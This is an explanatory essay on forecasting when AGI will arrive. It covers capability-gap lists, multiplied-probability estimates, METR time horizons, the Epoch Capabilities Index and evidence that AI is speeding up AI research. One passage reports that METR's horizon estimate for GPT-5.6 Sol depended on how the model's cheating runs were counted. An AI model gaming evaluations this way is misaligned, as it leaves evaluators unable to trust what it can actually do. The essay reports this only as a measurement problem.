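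The clearest change is in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as a test of this ability. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the second version, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The third version consists of games, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as testing how a system handles novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that leading models scored about 1% on it before OpenAI's Astra reached 62.7%. That jump is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have made no progress on planning or generalization.

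Astra's score rose to 99.9% when OpenAI replaced the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, with one that improved the model's memory. Memory was therefore holding Astra back, and outside software could supply much of what it lacked. But Forrester credits Astra only with learning within a single session. GPT-5 failed tests of memory across sessions, such as recalling last weekend's film or a rule agreed earlier in the week, so this gap has narrowed but not closed.

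Hallucination improved more slowly, at least until spring 2026. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. In April 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had yet recorded on a knowledge test, but hallucinated only modestly less than GPT-5.4 and more than other leading models.

AI vision was already improving between 2024 and 2025. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial-reasoning test in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while humans averaged 88.9%. But the best models barely beat chance on a test of whether events in a video are physically plausible.

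### What a score of 57% means

The time to AGI implied by a score of 57% depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress. If AI took 69 years, starting in 1956, to reach 57%, the other 43 points would take 69 × 0.43/0.57 = 52 years at the same average pace. The score rose by 30 points in the roughly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace the remaining 43 points would take only about three and a half years.

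Neither calculation is a sound forecast, because points don't measure time or effort. GPT-5 gained nothing over GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Much of the gain came from abilities that GPT-4 barely had, such as processing sound and images. Progress on those abilities doesn't show how long it will take to build a system that can remember what happened last week.

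The total also describes only one system at one time. Turning it into a probability of AGI by a given year requires some view of how fast the gaps will close, and two forecasters who agree on all ten scores could still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

An average also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Their equal weights are one choice among many. Taking the lowest of the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, which would hide real progress. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't directly predict automation, because it measures general abilities and not the specialised skills that jobs require.

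### Multiplying the steps

To turn a list into a probability, a forecaster can treat it as a chain of events that must all happen by a given date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that companies must already be using it on a large scale by 2043. They named ten steps:

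| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to one person's | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
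| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

P(all ten) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₁₀ | A₁, …, A₉).

The first five steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five ways of avoiding derailment bring the total down to 0.4%.

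The formula allows for the common objection that the steps are correlated, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But those probabilities are hard to estimate. Someone judging the fifth step has to picture a world that already has affordable human-level AI and good robots, where investors would be far keener to build chip factories than they were in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they raised their estimate for that step accordingly. They also judged war and regulation to be more likely in such a world, so the correlations don't all raise the probability of AGI.

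Small errors in the same direction compound quickly over ten steps. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. If the mean were 70%, the product would be 2.8%, and at 79% it would be about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. They argue that the event really has many requirements, and that getting above 10% takes unreasonably optimistic estimates.

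The cost step lowers the total the most and depends on a very uncertain input. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ in Cotra's model. They allow for AGI needing much less computation than a brain, but a forecaster who started from Cotra's figure would give this step a far higher probability. Raising that probability from 16% to 80% would bring the total to 2%.

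A chain of required steps also leaves out futures in which AGI arrives without one of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general enough to cover many designs, but the second step, fast learning, still looks avoidable. Even if a system takes five years to learn a job, its developer can then copy it, so slow learning need not prevent large-scale automation by 2043.

Other steps are unnecessary under a different definition of AGI. A test limited to cognitive work doesn't require robots, and a test of whether the technology exists doesn't require mass production. If the question is only whether anyone will have invented the algorithms and a way for AI to learn fast by 2043, at any running cost, only those two steps and the five derailments apply, which gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.38 ≈ 9%. Most of the gap between 0.4% and the low end of the judges' range therefore comes from cost,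 robots and mass production. A baseline for AI that can do cognitive work shouldn't use the 0.4%.

A forecast this low also leaves little room for the whole framework being wrong. One of the 25 interviewees had already made this point about a forecast of 0.1% within ten years. On some plausible views of AI progress the probability is 50%, so anyone who says 0.1% must be more than 99% sure that those views are mistaken. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 2% chance to a view on which transformative AGI by 2043 has a 50% chance must forecast at least 1%.

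### Waiting for the last gap to close

A second method drops the chain and treats AGI as arriving when the last gap closes. If Tᵢ is the year in which gap i closes, then

T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ), and P(T ≤ y) = P(T₁ ≤ y and … and Tₙ ≤ y).

The gaps can close in any order, and developers can work on all of them at once. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* takes this view and argues that AGI will arrive when each of its six problems has been solved. It gives no date, arguing that progress in basic science is hard to predict.

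Khoja and Hiscott take a similar approach to Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but are much more optimistic. They ask whether each gap needs routine engineering, a standard breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift like the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They think that routine engineering will probably be enough for everything except continual learning, and that continual learning needs a standard breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the original list, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made this forecast more secure.

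A score above 95% requires progress on continual learning, because a system needs at least half of the points for memory storage to reach it. But the sorting depends on judgement, because researchers find it hard to know whether a problem needs one good idea or several until somebody has solved it.

A forecaster with good estimates for every gap still needs to know how the gaps are related. Suppose there are five gaps, and each has an 80% chance of closing by 2035. If they are independent, the chance that all five close is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all close or none do, the chance is 80%.

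Something in between is more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance of fast progress, in which each gap has a 95% chance of closing, and slow progress, in which each has a 65% chance. Each gap still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five close is

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ = ½ × 77% + ½ × 12% = 44%.

The same assumptions give these results for a list of ten gaps:

| How the gaps are related | Five gaps | Ten gaps |
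|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 11% |
| Fast or slow progress for all | 44% | 31% |
| Perfectly correlated | 80% | 80% |

A forecaster who treats the missing capabilities as independent can get a lower probability of AGI just by splitting items on the list into smaller ones. Splitting "vision" into "recognising objects" and "reasoning about space" doesn't make AGI further away, unless the two parts together are harder than the original item seemed. Each part should get a higher probability than the whole did, and the forecaster should treat the two as correlated.

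Progress on different gaps is likely to be strongly correlated, because the same computing power, money and researchers go into closing most of them, and one weakness can appear under several headings. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. The apparent gap in reasoning was largely a gap in perception, so better vision would raise the scores for both.

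If each of five gaps has an 80% chance of closing by a given year, the chance that all five close could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how the gaps are related. It would be 0% if exactly one gap stayed open in every possible future and each of the five was equally likely to be that gap. That would be an odd coincidence, but competition for resources could push a little in that direction if, for example, laboratories neglected memory to work on vision.

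Correlation also affects how much a forecaster should learn when one gap closes. If the gaps are independent, the chance of closing the other four by 2035 is 0.8⁴ = 41%. In the fast-or-slow case it is 44%/80% = 56%, because the first success makes fast progress more likely.

### Adding months to a benchmark

A third method starts from a test that AI will soon master and adds time for whatever the test leaves out. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses this method, with extra estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch. It predicts when AI will reach the level of a superhuman coder, which is narrower than AGI. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast, and the company can afford to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers.

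Their starting point was RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks. They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best humans would achieve in eight hours per task. They then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve,

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

to the record scores over time, with the ceiling L at about 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland's own 80% interval for saturation was much wider, from September 2025 to January 2031.

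Next, each forecaster estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to cross each remaining gap:

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland, median | Lifland, 80% interval | Jurkovic, median | FutureSearch, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 2–144 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 0.5–18 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 0.8–45 | 3 | 18.3 |
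| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 0.5–4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5–6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1–48 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 | 1–30 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the column** | **42.5** | **6–295** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The milestones get strictly harder, so AI has to cross the gaps in order, and the total time is the sum of the times for each gap. Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation sampled gap sizes that were positively correlated. This makes the total less certain, because if one gap takes unusually long, the others probably will too. If the correlation were perfect, Lifland's 80% interval for the total would run from 6 months to almost 25 years, the sum in the table.

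Finally, the model converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time. It assumes that AI speeds up its own development, so that by the time a superhuman coder exists, algorithms are improving 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's estimate and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. It also subtracts a few months because companies' internal models are better than their public ones. The original medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

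Some of the problems were in the modelling. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after criticism, which moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. Over half of the shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. In December 2025 the supplement disclosed a coding error in the speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program could make progress 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87, which changed the median by about nine months.

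Other critics questioned whether the gaps were the right ones. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* accepts the forecast for RE-Bench but argues that an AI that had saturated it might still be very far from a superhuman coder in a real company. The largest differences in the table suggest that this part of the forecast is mostly judgement. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for AI to learn to work without ready-made feedback, while FutureSearch allowed 18. FutureSearch's reasons included the need to remember and weigh what dozens of colleagues want, which no coding test measures.

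Readers of a critique by the blogger titotal argued over the same issue. One suggested that AI systems might learn to solve tasks with clean feedback but still struggle with open-ended ones, so the forecast would describe a weaker kind of coder. Another replied that the forecast covers messy, open-ended research engineering, and that the added gaps are meant to allow for the difference. This reply clarifies what the forecast covers, but it doesn't show that six months, or eighteen, is long enough.

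*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) finds that events are moving at about 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted, so the overall scenario has held up better than this criticism might suggest. This finding doesn't test the separate gap estimates, since several errors could have cancelled out.

### Unknown gaps and moving tests

A list of missing capabilities can miss gaps that nobody has noticed yet. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* calls the benchmarks-and-gaps method historically unreliable because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires and find more gaps once AI has passed the original ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that, with earlier benchmarks, it was generally clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near AGI, but concedes that the history is a warning and that people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

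Some gaps are obvious to people who use AI at work but hard to turn into a test. A programmer may lose to a model in a coding contest and still be better at the job, for reasons that no benchmark captures. Researchers tend to list the gaps they can measure, so their lists probably leave out more gaps of this kind than of any other.

Lifland and Jurkovic included a separate entry for unknown gaps, which makes up 13% of Lifland's total and 20% of FutureSearch's. A forecaster using the last-gap method can make a similar allowance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the five-item list missed a gap, and a missed gap would have a 50% chance of closing by 2035. If this is independent of the listed gaps, the 44% estimate is multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which lowers it to 33%.

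Lists can also include abilities that AGI doesn't need, which makes the estimate too low. If one of the five gaps turned out to be irrelevant, the fast-or-slow calculation would give 50% instead of 44%. Experts in the 2019–20 interviews disagreed about whether many of the items were necessary, so this is hard to judge in advance.

Workarounds raise the same difficulty. A developer can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it an enormous amount of text to read at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and don't count it as memory, partly because it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. LEAP's test is whether AI outperforms professionals at their work, so any workaround that gets the work done within the cost limit would count. Whether a gap remains can thus depend on the forecaster's definition of AGI.

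The tests also change. Each version of ARC-AGI has replaced one that models were beginning to master. Replacing a test makes sense if the old puzzles no longer measure the ability researchers care about, as can happen when companies train on very similar questions. But a forecaster who swaps in the new version without saying so will keep reporting a gap however much AI improves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that graders can always use the best tests available. This makes their list harder to game, but scores from 2025 and 2028 may not measure quite the same thing.

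A forecaster can limit this by writing down, when making the forecast, what would count as closing each gap, and by continuing to score models on the old test even after adopting a new one. For memory, the forecaster would have to specify whether a model passes if it can remember last week only with outside software like Astra's harness.

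## Reviews of recent progress

A forecaster who scores each new model on the same test gets a trend, which supplies the pace that a list of gaps lacks. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every D months, stands at H₀ today and must reach H* before AGI exists. If the pace holds, the wait is

D × log₂(H*/H₀).

Tests can provide D and H₀ but not H*, the threshold at which the trend means AGI, because nobody has an AGI to test. Forecasters have to choose H* by judgement, so two who agree on every measurement can still get dates years apart.

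In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that measures of AI capability mean what people take them to mean. Unlike the Celsius scale, no such measure has equal steps, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a large one at the other. A claim that progress has sped up may therefore depend on which scale the forecaster uses.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures each AI's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish tasks of that length.

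METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST and a set of short software problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

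P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, H is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so b is about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task then cuts the odds of success by a third, which lowers the chance of success from 50% on a 12-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour task. Taken literally, the curve would put the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need far more tasks to measure them.

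Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
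| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

The table stops in April because models became too capable for the test. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended on how cheating was counted. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but METR endorsed none of these estimates.

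In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

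Independent analysts have checked METR's time horizon trend, and the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would move a forecast date by only about five months.

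Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because some of the past growth was easier, extrapolating from it could give dates for AGI that are too early.

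The choice of threshold matters at least as much as any of this. The next table starts from the early Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and assumes a doubling every 129 days:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year | 9.3 | Summer 2029 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | Early 2030 |
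| No finite horizon is enough | Unlimited | Never |

The last row is a serious possibility for AGI. In a January note, a lead author on the time-horizon paper points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration (METR, 2026). The data don't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job alone or would still need a manager. Horizons also vary widely by kind of work. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest of these trends, while METR's main chart follows one of the fastest.

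### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index built from many tests can keep rising after any one of them saturates. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, with a statistical model in which a system's expected score depends on how far its ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at that rate.

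The ECI covers more kinds of ability than METR's tasks do, but its units are even harder to interpret. People can picture a task that takes a month, but nobody knows what an ECI score of 200 would look like. A forecaster who guesses that AGI corresponds to 200 would expect it just under two years after the record, while a guess of 250 would put it five and a half years after.

### The AI Futures Project's model

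The AI Futures Project does choose thresholds, and it publishes them with its forecasts. It has moved on from the benchmark-plus-gaps method of *AI 2027* to a model with three main milestones:

- An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when such a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
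- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

None of these milestones is HLMI, because none requires physical work. The third is close to AGI in the sense of matching humans across most cognitive work, though the comparison is with top experts.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the original version, the forecaster chose the time horizon an automated coder would need and how fast horizons were doubling, and the model calculated the effective compute required. It then added a feedback loop in which AI does more of the research, so algorithms improve faster and better AI arrives sooner.

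Another input is whether the doublings speed up. There is a good argument that they should, since an AGI would presumably have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. At a constant pace, the 80% horizon takes 3.3 years to grow from 3.1 hours to one working year. It takes 2.2 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 5.1 years if each takes 10% more. According to the January note, plausible values of this input can move the model's first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose between them.

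*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) changed two of the inputs. Kokotajlo cut the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5, because METR's revised task set and its newest measurements both showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

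A plain exponential roughly shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Growing from Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon to the required horizon takes 68 months with the old inputs and 43 with the new ones. Changing only the doubling time shortens the wait by 18 months, while changing only the required horizon shortens it by 9. The change to the required horizon rests on one person's impression of one model, and no measurement could have confirmed it.

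The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tackled the threshold problem by adding two other ways to set it: the revenue of AI companies and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

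5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 = 21 months,

which points to May 2028.

Nobody knows the current uplift very well. In a trial with software developers, METR (2026) got estimates of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considers a lower bound. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed work where AI helps most. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4. Using 1.04 in the formula moves the forecast for the automated coder to 2030, and using 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

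All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are for the automated coder and assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. The three forecasters use the same model and data, but their 90% dates differ by up to forty years.

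### AI speeding up AI research

Feedback from AI research had been the least measured part of the model. METR studied it at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, at the company's invitation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

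METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its historical rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

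Most of the public evidence comes from an internal version of the ECI, on which progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica notes that this result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure would be consistent with a real speed-up at Anthropic that the rest of the industry only partly shared.

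The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Part of the rise may be a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, in which case doubling the pace for future years would be a mistake. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay (2026) replots the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits quite well.

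Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more trust than a company's own claim, but readers have to trust METR for a large part of it.

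Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, provides one check on METR's estimate. Anthropic reported publicly in August that the speed-up was a factor of less than 2. The private version of the report, which METR read, had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's internal estimate was therefore close to METR's, though the two drew on much of the same data.

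### From a twofold speed-up to a forecast

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who created the biological anchors model, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows both because developers use more computation and because they find better algorithms. If each supplies half of the growth and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to triple for total growth to double. If algorithms supply two thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a 2- to 3-fold increase.

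Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates an uplift of very roughly 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement somewhat supports METR's estimate, though every step depends on an assumption and employees may overrate their tools.

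Faster coding alone could not easily produce an uplift of 10. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding only doubles output. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning to infer researchers' uplift from the growth in Anthropic's code, and says others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A reader objected that faster coding had let their own team test more product ideas, but the team hadn't found good ones any more often. More code is weak evidence of faster research if the extra code is worth less.

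METR's assessment was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's third update of the year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

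In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of the update's contributors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They rest on several calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
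|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra software uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

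The methods agree closely, but most of them use data from one company, so an error in that data would affect them together. The February 2027 figure also comes from keeping only the runs that match the new observation, which assumes that the model already contained the right explanation, with unusual settings. The model gave that observation less than a 4% chance, so its structure may be wrong instead, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why it had failed. They also found that requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates.

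### Reasons to expect less

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, which has similar models, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

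In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Google released several stronger models between the October report and the interview, so the situation may have changed. But the report used a measured index and the interview gave no comparable figure, so the report should count for more until Google publishes an update.

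Tests on real work give another reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) graded six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models with similar ECI scores can evidently differ a good deal at a job, which makes the index a poor guide to when AI will be able to do most jobs.

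Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes extrapolation more broadly, using data released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. Because METR hasn't measured the latest models, other forecasters estimate these models' time horizons from ECI scores. For the same models at 80% success, these estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

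A constant gap of a factor of 33, or five doublings, would delay a forecast by a little under two years at METR's pace but would not overturn it. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if growth on real work stays slower, the delay will keep lengthening.

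Naam also considers the objection that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. This matters a great deal at 80% success, which no AI could reach if more than a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible. Naam can't rule out that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

One explanation for the gap between models' performance on tests and at work is how developers train them. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. There is no similarly quick way to check a choice of research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was unsurprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks and welcomed the inclusion of more creative ones.

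Even some people who expect fast progress disagree with the AI Futures Project's dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting. Mowshowitz's reason is that past observations are noisy and small changes in an accelerating trend shift the date substantially.

### Updating a baseline on progress

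Forecasters should update a baseline for new progress by multiplying its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI will arrive by the given year than if it won't. Suppose the baseline is 20% for AGI by 2030, and a twofold speed-up is seen at a leading company by late 2026. A forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 20% to 43%.

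Doubts about the measurement bring L closer to 1. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the study would have reported a twofold speed-up regardless of the true speed-up. The chance of such a report becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 60% = 68% if AGI is near, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 20% = 36% if it isn't. L falls to 1.9 and the new probability to 32%.

The evidence should also move a baseline less if the forecasters behind it had already allowed for some of it. If they had counted a fraction c of its weight, measured by the logarithm of L, the remaining update is

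O′ = O × L^(1 − c).

Suppose the baseline is 20%, the evidence from recent progress has a likelihood ratio of L = 3, and the forecasters had already counted half of that evidence (c = ½). The multiplier is then √3 ≈ 1.73, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.43 and the probability to 30%. The probability would rise to 43% if the forecasters had counted none of the evidence, and stay at 20% if they had counted all of it.

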